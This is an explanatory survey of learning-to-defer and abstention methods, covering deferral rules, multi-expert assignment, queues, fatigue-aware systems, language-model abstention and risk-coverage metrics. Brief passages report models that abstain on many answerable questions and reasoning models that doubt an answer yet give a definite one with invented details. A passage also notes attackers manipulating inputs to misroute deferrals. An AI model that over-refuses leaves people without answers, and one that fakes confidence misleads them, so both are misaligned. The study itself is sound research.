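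A deferral rule relies on estimates of the model's accuracy and the expert's, and either may be wrong. Choosing the wrong one to answer adds more errors the more their true accuracies differ, and if they are equally accurate, the choice doesn't matter. Wrongly deferring images of type A adds 5 errors per 100 images, and wrongly keeping images of type B adds 10.

The estimate of the expert's accuracy is often less certain than the model's because it rests on fewer records. Suppose a dermatologist was right on 34 of 40 past images of a rare kind. That is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%. If the model is right on 80% of such images, the records don't show whether the dermatologist or the model should handle them.

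Montreuil (2026) warns that attackers may also cause errors deliberately, by altering inputs so that the system sends cases to a weaker decision-maker or overwhelms the human experts with them. For example, a fraudster might try to keep a purchase away from the analyst who would recognise it as fraud. Montreuil's earlier work offers defences with theoretical guarantees against such attacks.

Some systems take uncertainty into account when they decide whether to defer. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added a measure of diagnostic uncertainty to a system that detects fluid around the lungs. The system then deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, and its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive diagnoses that are right, stayed at 0.96.

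*Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) shows uncertainty in the deferral rule by having it output a set of choices, which may contain "defer", "don't defer", both or neither. The paper uses *conformal prediction*, which starts with held-out cases for which the right choice is known. The designer measures how badly the rule's estimate fitted the right choice in each case and picks a cutoff that, say, 90% of these cases stay within. For a new case, the set contains every choice that stays within the cutoff. If new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, the set contains the right choice at least 90% of the time.

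When the set contains both choices, the rule can't determine whether the model or the expert should answer. Fang and Nalisnick use this information in two ways. The system can withhold a decision, which their earlier workshop paper calls abstention, or it can consult both the model and the expert and look for agreement, which the paper calls consensus prediction. If the system abstains, a clinic might send the case for a biopsy. Fang and Nalisnick report safer decisions on tasks including image classification and hate speech detection.

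The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for the cases where the set contains only one choice. Suppose 40 of every 100 sets contain both choices. Those sets are always right, so all 10 of the allowed errors could fall among the other 60. The rule would then be wrong in up to 17% of the cases where it gives a single choice of who should answer.

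## Deferring to several experts with limited time

The simple deferral rule compares the model with a single expert who has labelled every training case, is always available and never gets better or worse. A dermatology department has several readers with different strengths, and most of them have labelled only some of the past images. They can read a limited number of images a day, and they get tired.

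Researchers have dropped these assumptions one at a time, but mostly in simulations. Experts' answers are expensive to collect, so many tests use simple simulated experts, as Alves, Leitão and colleagues note in *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*.

### One expert or several

For each expert *j*, the system estimates the chance *p_j(x)* that the expert would be right about image *x* and subtracts *γ_j*, the cost of that expert's time. It sends the image to the expert with the highest result, unless the model's own chance of being right is at least as high as that result.

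An expert's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether they should get a particular case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses conformal prediction to get a set of plausible labels for each image. If the set has one label, the model answers. If it has two, such as melanoma and benign mole, the system picks the expert who has been best at telling those two apart in the past. The image can therefore go to a dermatologist who often confuses harmless growths with each other but is good at telling melanomas from moles, even if a colleague has a better overall record.

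This method needs no training beyond the original classifier. In a test on skin images with nine simulated experts, a standard network alone was right 81.2% of the time and the best expert 80.6%. Together they reached 89.6%, with 39% of the images going to an expert. The best trained system reached 89.2% and deferred only 15% of the images, but it needed 8,000 labels from each expert, while this method needed 840. On everyday photographs, with experts based on labels from real people, the method came within about 0.3 points of the best trained system.

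One weakness is that the method ignores past cases in which an expert chose a label outside the set. If a dermatologist has mistaken many melanomas for warts, those errors don't count when the set contains only melanoma and benign mole, even though the dermatologist could make the same mistake on the new image.

A clinic can also ask more than one expert. Suppose three dermatologists are each right on 80% of some two-class images and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is then right 89.6% of the time. The third dermatologist has to read an image only if the first two disagree, which happens 32% of the time, so each image needs 2.32 readings on average. Compared with a single reader, this committee makes 9.6 fewer errors per 100 images but needs 132 more readings, or about 14 per error avoided. The gain is smaller if the dermatologists tend to misjudge the same images.

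The system can also choose the size of the committee before anyone reads the image. Bary and colleagues credit Verma and colleagues (2023) with using conformal prediction to form groups of experts. Such a system might send an image to one specialist if that person is clearly the most reliable, and to several people otherwise.

### Experts with few labelled cases

A clinic that can pay for only a few more labels should choose carefully which images to ask about. Choosing which examples to label is called active querying, or active learning. In the thesis *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson (2024) credits Charusaie and colleagues with applying it to deferral.

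Labels are most useful when they could change whether the model or the dermatologist answers. If the model is right on 99% of one kind of image, it will probably keep those images whatever the dermatologist's record. Labels help more when the two are similarly accurate, as with the rare images on which the model was right 80% of the time and the dermatologist 34 times out of 40. If the dermatologist were right on 340 out of 400, the 95% interval for their accuracy would be about 81% to 88%, enough to justify deferring. However, this would require 360 more labels for a single kind of image.

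Another option is to predict the missing labels. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, train a network that uses a few of an expert's past answers to predict whether that expert would be right about another image. If the network predicts a right answer, it uses the true label as the expert's synthetic label, and otherwise it uses a random wrong one. The designer then trains the deferral system on these labels. The system can also adjust its deferral rule to an expert who was not part of the training, using 50 of that person's past answers and no retraining.

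Ramgolam and colleagues tested this with ten simulated experts, five of whom were not included in the label-generation training. Each expert was always right about eight of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and always wrong about the other two. With 100 labels per expert, the system was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone and about 82% for the experts alone. A version that treated all experts alike was right 85.8% of the time, so adapting to each expert added 3 percentage points.

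Real experts are much harder to predict from a few answers. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that inconsistent answers in the small starting set can badly damage the results. They also deliberately chose a weak classifier to leave room for improvement. When they made the experts right about only two classes, the system did 3.6 points worse than the classifier alone.

### Two experts and five images

Suppose the simple rule would defer five images, but dermatologist A has time for only two and dermatologist B for only one. The table shows how likely each dermatologist is to be right and two ways to assign the images.

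| Image | Model | A | B | Best expert first | Best assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 90% | A | B |
| 2 | 55% | 90% | 60% | A | A |
| 3 | 70% | 90% | 72% | Model | A |
| 4 | 65% | 80% | 68% | Model | Model |
| 5 | 80% | 84% | 88% | B | Model |
| **Expected right answers** | **3.30** | | | **4.08** | **4.15** |

A is the best reader for the first four images. Under "best expert first", A takes the two of these where A improves most on the model, and B takes image 5. Giving image 1 to B, who is almost as good at it as A, is better because A then has time for image 3, on which B would hardly improve on the model.

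In general, the system has to solve

$$\max_{a}\; \sum_i \sum_j p_j(x_i)\, a_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1, \quad \sum_i a_{ij} \le C_j$$

Here *a_ij* is 1 if image *i* goes to decision-maker *j* and 0 otherwise, and *C_j* is the number of images *j* can take. The model is one of the decision-makers and has no limit. The first condition gives every image exactly one decision-maker, and the second keeps the experts within their capacity.

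The ordinary deferral rule gives the same assignment if *γ* is 0.17 for A and 0.10 for B. Image 1 then scores 0.95 − 0.17 = 0.78 for A and 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for B, so it goes to B. A clinic can therefore set a penalty for using each expert's time and assign images one by one, without waiting for a full batch. However, the penalties will be wrong if there are more difficult images than usual that day.

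### Switching strategies in fraud detection

Banks have a similar problem when a model flags more suspicious account applications than their analysts can read. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for testing deferral in this setting, includes the answers of 50 synthetic analysts. Fraudsters also change their methods, so a system's estimates of who is likely to be right may soon be outdated.

In a paper also titled *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should switch between deferral strategies depending on how uncertain it is. They report that two methods based on this principle outperform earlier ones in fraud detection.

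In Pearson's thesis, the system decides when to switch by estimating how common similar applications were in the training data, separately for fraudulent and honest applications. If the new application is unusual for both classes, the system sends it to an analyst who still has time, preferring those with the best average record. Otherwise, it uses learning to defer. The system assigns a whole batch at once, much as in the five-image example.

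Pearson tested this on a synthetic version of a real bank's data, with five synthetic analysts who could take 40% of the flagged applications. He randomly altered 20% of the test applications to imitate a change in the data. A missed fraud counted as a loss of 1 and a false alarm as a loss of 0.056. The table shows the average loss per 100 applications.

| Strategy | Mild changes | Strong changes |
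|---|---|---|
| Switching | 5.18 | 4.83 |
| Learning to defer only | 5.55 | 5.89 |
| Learning to reject only | 5.39 | 5.75 |
| Random assignment | 5.70 | 6.08 |

When the changes were strong, switching reduced the loss by 18% compared with learning to defer. When Pearson altered only the numerical entries, the two methods had nearly equal losses (5.06 and 5.07). The gain also depends on analysts handling unfamiliar applications better than the model does. The simulated analysts did, but a bank would have to check whether its own staff do.

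### Queues

Assigning cases in batches works less well in content moderation, where posts arrive all the time and a harmful one can do damage while it waits. Thodoris Lykouris and Wentao Weng study a system that decides whether to leave a post up for now, whether to send it to a human reviewer, and which waiting post the reviewers should take next. The system learns only from posts that people have reviewed, so a long queue also slows its learning.

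Lykouris and Weng's main result is a proof that their method comes close to an idealised benchmark. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) write in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that this benchmark plans with average arrival and review rates, and assumes that reviewers immediately see every post they receive. The analysis models reviewers as a mathematical process and involves no real people.

Saketos and colleagues work out how a queue changes the deferral rule itself. They assume that the experts are always right, so the only reasons not to defer are the cost of a review and the wait. For the last case before the system closes, their rule is to defer if

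$$c_e\,(1-p_M) \;>\; c_{\text{exp}} + c_{\text{hold}}\left(\frac{b+1}{\mu} - 1\right)$$

The left side is the expected loss if the model answers, where *p_M* is its chance of being right and *c_e* is the loss from an error. On the right, *c*_exp is the penalty for a review and *c*_hold is the penalty for keeping one case waiting for one time step. The expression in brackets is the expected wait when *b* cases are already waiting and the experts finish a case in each step with probability *μ*. The next table uses the values from the paper's experiments: *c_e* = 1, *c*_exp = 0.25, *c*_hold = 0.03 and *μ* = 0.35.

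| Cases waiting | Expected wait | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 steps | 69% |
| 3 | 10.4 steps | 44% |
| 7 | 21.9 steps | 9% |

The queue therefore replaces the constant *γ* with a penalty that rises as more cases wait. Earlier in the day, the rule must also include the delay that one more case would cause for later cases.

*p_M* may be unknown at first, and the system receives the right answer only for cases it defers. If the model happens to be right on its first few cases of some kind, the system may overestimate the model's accuracy, stop deferring such cases and never correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises towards the observed accuracy as reviews come in. This makes the system defer more at the start, when experts have reviewed few cases.

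A test of the method used a simulated queue, with language models answering mathematics and medical exam questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence score. On the medical questions, this score was a weak indicator of accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the better model was right only 79% of the time. A system that treated the score as a probability had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the new method.

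### Experts who tire or change

People's accuracy can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A deferral rule based on the average would underrate the radiologists early in the morning and overrate them later.

If the work itself tires the expert, each deferral makes them a little less accurate on later cases. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulate experts who improve briefly as they warm up and then get worse with each case they read. On images of colon tissue, for example, the experts started at 80% to 90% accuracy, peaked at 90% to 100% and eventually fell towards 60% to 70%. The system counts the cases it has sent to the expert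 and learns by trial and error when to defer, within a set workload. It has to save the expert's most accurate period for the images where their help is most useful.

Across several image datasets, this system was more accurate than four earlier methods at every level of coverage between the two extremes. But the simulation suits the method very well, because an expert's errors depend only on the number of cases they have read, which the system counts, and not on how hard the image is. The simulated experts also recover only overnight, so a break during the day doesn't reduce their errors.

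Mou and colleagues use a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, instead of assuming a particular pattern of fatigue. For each case, the network receives the image and whether the expert's most recent checked answer was right. It can learn from training data how accuracy usually changes over a session, then adjust if the current expert does better or worse than usual.

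The main test used simulated experts whose accuracy was modelled on three real people who had labelled CIFAR-10 photographs. The system was right 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% for a system that ignored time. Mou and colleagues also replayed the 200 answers each person had given. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the last could be due to chance.

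Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern rather than from detecting changes. Removing feedback on the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern, but even when the expert's accuracy temporarily dropped by an extra 15 points, feedback added only 0.58 points for one of the three. A clinic whose readers tire at about the same time every day could therefore get most of the benefit from a deferral rule based on the time of day.

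If a system that relies on feedback stops deferring to a tired expert, it gets no new answers from them and can't tell when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still deferring an occasional case to that expert to check.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, build such checks into a system for experts who change over time and who come and go. After each case, the system learns only whether the answer it used was right. It usually takes the option that looks best, but sometimes picks one at random to learn more. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that the system's total extra loss over *T* cases, compared with the best fixed rule of the same type, grows no faster than *T*^(2/3). The bound on the extra loss per case therefore falls about tenfold when the number of cases grows a thousandfold.

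The random choices would be hard to accept in medicine. Because the options include labels as well as experts, the system would occasionally give a patient a diagnosis picked at random. A clinic could limit the random choices to qualified readers, but the proof assumes that every option can be chosen at random.

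## Abstention in language models

Language models write their answers instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, which makes it harder to decide when they should abstain. Punzi and colleagues focus their survey on classifiers partly because a classifier's uncertainty is easier to estimate, and they consider generative models still too unpredictable for high-stakes decisions.

### Why free text is harder

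A classifier assigns one probability to each label, but a language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), so the probability of a single answer is split between many wordings. Suppose a model asked who discovered penicillin would write "Alexander Fleming" 30% of the time, "It was Fleming" 25%, "Fleming discovered it" 20% and "Louis Pasteur" 25%. The model names Fleming 75% of the time, though no single wording has a probability above 30%. Length also lowers the probability of a wording. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of only 12%.

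Adding up the probabilities of the wordings doesn't solve the problem, because 75% is how often the model would write "Fleming", which may differ from the chance that the answer is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints results showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after it had learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found a similar change in four families of small open models. Training on preferences between answers raised their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 percentage points, while their accuracy hardly changed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that such training can reward confident answers whether or not they are right, which is one likely reason for the change.

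Some questions also have no right answer as they stand. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. A good reply would ask for the weight or explain how to calculate the dose. *AbstentionBench* counts both as abstentions because neither gives a definite answer.

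### Three kinds of confidence signal

The simplest signal is *stated confidence*. The designer asks the model for an answer and then how likely it is to be right. Moon's models usually gave figures close to 100%, but were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions when they had to answer. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer in a new chat and asks whether it is correct, with two lettered options. The designer then reads the probability of the letter for "correct". This avoids the problem that one answer can be worded in many ways, but the probability still needs recalibrating on questions with known answers.

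The second signal is *agreement among repeated samples*. If a model gives a different birthday each time someone asks for the same person's, it probably has no stable answer, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple version on 4,326 factual questions:

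1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers are consistent.
3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

The table shows the results. The error rates follow from the scores that Kalai and colleagues published.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
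| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. The model made the remaining errors consistently, and more samples would catch only some of them. The check requires three calls to the model instead of one.

The third signal comes from a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built one for a model that determines whether spinal MRI reports describe a narrowing of the spine. For each token of the model's response, the network's last layer produces a list of 5,120 numbers. Strong and colleagues averaged these lists over the whole response and trained the probe to predict the diagnosis from the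 average. The further the probe's probability is from 0.5, the more confident the system is.

The probe was much better calibrated than the probabilities the model stated in its text. Its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.27 for the stated ones. About 95% of the labels were negative, which makes the probe look better calibrated than it is, but it still did better on a measure that gives more weight to the rarer high probabilities (0.08 compared with 0.23). A designer needs access to the model's internals to build such a probe, so this signal is usually unavailable for commercial models.

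A model's internal state may contain information that its answer does not reflect. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) studies reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. It reports that their internal states differ between solvable and unsolvable problems, even though the models often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

Researchers can also make a model abstain by changing its internal state. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the internal state made four of five models abstain completely on 83% to 97% of questions that had answers. Random patterns did so on 1% to 6%. The pattern therefore controls whether a model abstains, but it doesn't identify which questions the model should abstain on.

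### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with even a 5% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this grading, and the tenth gave only partial credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers choose models and training methods by their scores on such tests, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

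Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a confidence threshold. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)\,t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Answering is better than abstaining only if this is positive, which requires *p* to be greater than the threshold *t*. The rule is equivalent to Chow's, with *t* equal to 1 − *R*.

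| Threshold *t* | Score for a wrong answer | Expected score, *p* = 0.6 | Expected score, *p* = 0.8 | Expected score, *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | −3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from grading. The best evidence is the 2026 test of the agreement check. Under ordinary grading, the check lowered every model's score because it removed some right answers, so developers competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use it. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, the check raised every model's score. This shows that grading can discourage a useful method, but it doesn't show that changing the tests would change how developers train their models.

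Stating the rule is also not enough to make current models follow it. The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the agreement check, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have done better by never answering.

Moon found that smaller open models responded to the wording of the instructions but barely to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the 12 versions tested abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than 1 percentage point.

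A designer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon recalibrated P(True) on questions with known answers and gave the model's answer only when the result was above *t*. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the system answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were right. But after recalibration on general trivia, the system answered too many questions about lesser-known subjects, and at a threshold of 0.75 it scored worse than if it had never answered. A clinic that uses a language model therefore needs labelled examples from its own cases, just as it would for a classifier.

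### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train a model to output "I don't know." They first collect questions with known answers and estimate how likely the model is to get each right. Then they train it to answer when that estimate is high and to decline when it is low.

Moon did this with OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and included the threshold in the question. Moon trained one version with two thresholds (0.5 and 0.9) and another with four (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). The table shows the share of questions each version answered after training.

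| Threshold in the question | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% |

The first version answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, although a lower threshold should make a model answer more. The second version did not have this problem, but it was also trained on more examples, which may account for some of the improvement. Both versions were fragile, and when Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words", they answered about 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75. The method worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, so these failures may be partly specific to OLMo 3.

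Training a model to abstain may make it decline more often without making it better at choosing when to decline. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned to abstain better, and gave them search results with each question. One model, Trust-Align 3B, declined 395 answerable questions. Its base model correctly answered 43% of these and 50% of the answerable questions that Trust-Align attempted, so the declined questions were only slightly harder. All three fine-tuned models traded answers for abstentions at about the same rate as ordinary models that happened to abstain more.

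### AbstentionBench and later tests

AbstentionBench was the first broad test of whether models abstain when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets, which together contained more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Each question was unanswerable because it had no known answer, rested on a false premise, lacked essential details, or depended on personal opinion, on events after the model's training or on what the user meant. Another language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human judgements on 88% of a sample.

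The 20 models tested did well on questions with no known answer but poorly on most others. On one set of medical questions, they almost never abstained when they should have. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing details. Instructions that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

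The results on size and reasoning have held up so far. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with versions that lacked the reasoning training. The reasoning models still had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention on underspecified tasks. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Within the GPT-5.4 family, larger models abstained about as often as smaller ones, and more reasoning effort made them abstain less. Across six models, the abstention rate was 41% when the object was missing, but under 3% when the instruction could refer to more than one object.

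The models in AbstentionBench rarely abstained on questions they could have answered, but some recent models now abstain very often. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research, always with "I abstain from answering" as an option. Even when the right answer was on the list, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time and the three Claude models 36% to 49%. Two other ChatGPT models almost never abstained.

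Many of these abstentions may have been sensible, since a model without access to the research papers might not know the findings. A better test was to replace the right answer with a wrong one. When the researchers did this, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the largest rise was 11 points, for Astra.

Astra's published scores imply that it chose the right answer about 34% of the time when that answer was among the options, and a wrong one only 3% of the time. When the right answer was removed, it chose a wrong one about 26% of the time. It seems to have picked the most plausible option on many questions, which worked well only when the right answer was there. A model that abstains often may therefore still choose an answer when none of the options is right.

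### Systems that hand cases to a person

When a model abstains, the person who takes the case usually gets no help with it. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, see this as a weakness of deferral and propose that models give people useful information instead of decisions. The *guided deferral* system of Strong and colleagues decides the clear cases itself and passes the uncertain ones, with written guidance, to a person.

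For each possible diagnosis in an MRI report, the model writes the best argument for it, the best argument against it, a conclusion and a probability. In one example, the report described a narrowed opening pressing on a nerve but never named the condition, and the model gave a probability of 60%. The system defers the cases where the probe's probability is closest to 0.5. For the cases it keeps, it averages the probe's probability with the one the model wrote. The model is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere.

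In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who were not spine specialists judged the 30 most uncertain of 540 predictions. They first gave their own answer. If it differed from the model's, they saw the guidance and could change their answer. Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and on average they also outperformed the model.

The result is promising, but the study doesn't show that the written reasons helped. There were only two possible answers, so participants who saw the guidance also learned that the model disagreed with them, and no group was told only about the disagreement. Participants also had no reason to reconsider when they made the same mistake as the model. Specialists might gain less, since they would presumably make fewer errors without help.

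AI agents can hand over finished work in a similar way. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that check patient records, for example to see whether a patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan. A rule then either accepts the agent's verdict or sends it to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but to reach 76% reliability, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A hospital that chose between them on accuracy alone could need 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases.

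Agents can also ask for help in the middle of a task. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a maze in which an agent and a person each controlled a figure and tried to get either figure to a target in as few turns as possible. On each turn, the agent could move its own figure, ask the person to move in a suggested direction, or let the person choose. The researchers varied whose figure started closer to the target. Four of them played the human role in a total of 480 games.

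| Model | Mazes solved alone | Involved the person first, equal routes | Involved the person first, person closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 2.5% | 77.5% |

These three models mostly asked for help when it was useful. A fourth, Command R, solved only 22% of the mazes alone. It involved the person often, but was no more selective when the person was closer. Counting requests for help would therefore have made Command R, the weakest agent, look the most cooperative.

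No model let the person choose the direction on the first turn. That made sense here, because the agents could see the whole maze and the person only part of it. The agents could also work out from the map exactly how much the person could help, whereas an agent working with a clinician or a programmer would have to estimate it.

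## How abstention and deferral are evaluated

Two models that are about equally accurate can need very different amounts of human review, as with the agents that checked patient records. Researchers therefore measure a model's errors at many levels of coverage. If a person decides the cases the model leaves unanswered, researchers also have to count that person's errors.

### The risk-coverage curve

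Suppose a model labels five images, and we rank them by confidence score, highest first. In that order, the labels are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. As we lower the confidence threshold, the model answers on one more image at a time.

| Coverage | Newest label | Errors so far | Errors / images answered | Errors / all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
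| 60% | Wrong | 1 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| 80% | Right | 1 | 1/4 | 0.2 |
| 100% | Wrong | 2 | 2/5 | 0.4 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.197** | **0.16** |

The selective risk is the number of errors divided by the number of images answered, and the *risk-coverage curve* plots it against coverage. The average of the five selective risks, 0.197, is the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC). The *generalized risk* is the same number of errors divided by all five images, which is the share of all images that the model labels wrongly. Its average, 0.16, is the *area under the generalized risk-coverage curve* (AUGRC). Lower is better for both areas.

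Not everyone computes the areas the same way. Joining the points for generalized risk with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an area of 0.12 instead of 0.16. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) points out that this choice can change which of two methods ranks higher. The difference between the two areas equals the error rate divided by twice the number of images, so it hardly matters for a test on 1,000 images.

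An AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how well it ranks its predictions, so it is hard to interpret without a reference point. The melanoma model mislabels 120 of 1,000 images. If its confidence scores were random, its selective risk would be about 12% at every coverage and its AURC would be 0.12. With a perfect ranking, its AURC would be about 0.0075. Jürgens and colleagues use random ranking as a baseline and report a relative AURC.

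### The case for AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC is a poor way to compare methods. They accept selective risk at a fixed threshold, where it measures how likely the model's answer to a patient is to be wrong, but object to averaging it over all thresholds. The average counts a confident error many times, including at thresholds where the model accepts few other images and the error therefore makes up a large share of the risk. In the five-image example, an error on the most confident image would add 0.457 to AURC, over 11 times as much as an error on the least confident one, compared with 5 times as much for AUGRC.

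Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the weight of an error in a large dataset. If *G* is the share of cases with a confidence score no higher than this one, the weights are

$$w_{\text{AURC}} = -\ln(1-G), \qquad w_{\text{AUGRC}} = G$$

An error at the 99th percentile of confidence counts almost seven times as much as one at the median in AURC, but only about twice as much in AUGRC, as follows from AUGRC's definition. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) add in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* that the order of highly confident cases often means little, so AURC gives the most weight to the noisiest part of the ranking.

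As a result, AURC can prefer a system that is worse in every respect. We made up two systems that each label ten images.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong labels (1 = most confident) | 1, 9, 10 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that a right label outranks a wrong one | 67% | 50% |
| AURC | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| AUGRC | 0.13 | 0.22 |

System B is less accurate than System A and ranks its labels no better than chance, but it has the lower AURC because System A mislabeled the image it was most confident about.

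Traub and colleagues found a real example on the CIFAR-10 photographs. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. They attribute this to a handful of the first method's 446 errors, which it made with high confidence. Four of these produced the first peaks in its risk-coverage curve. The photographs behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly penalise a model for flaws in the dataset.

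AUGRC also has a simple meaning. If you pick two cases at random, it is the chance that the first is wrong and has the higher confidence score. Traub and colleagues show that, for a classifier with accuracy *a*,

$$\text{AUGRC} = a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Here AUROC is the chance that a right prediction ranks above a wrong one. In the five-image example, it is 5/6. The formula then gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, which is the area under the straight lines.

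Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets to see whether the choice of metric matters in practice. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. The rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the test data, so chance probably doesn't explain the changes. But a change in the top three could be as small as two adjacent methods swapping ranks.

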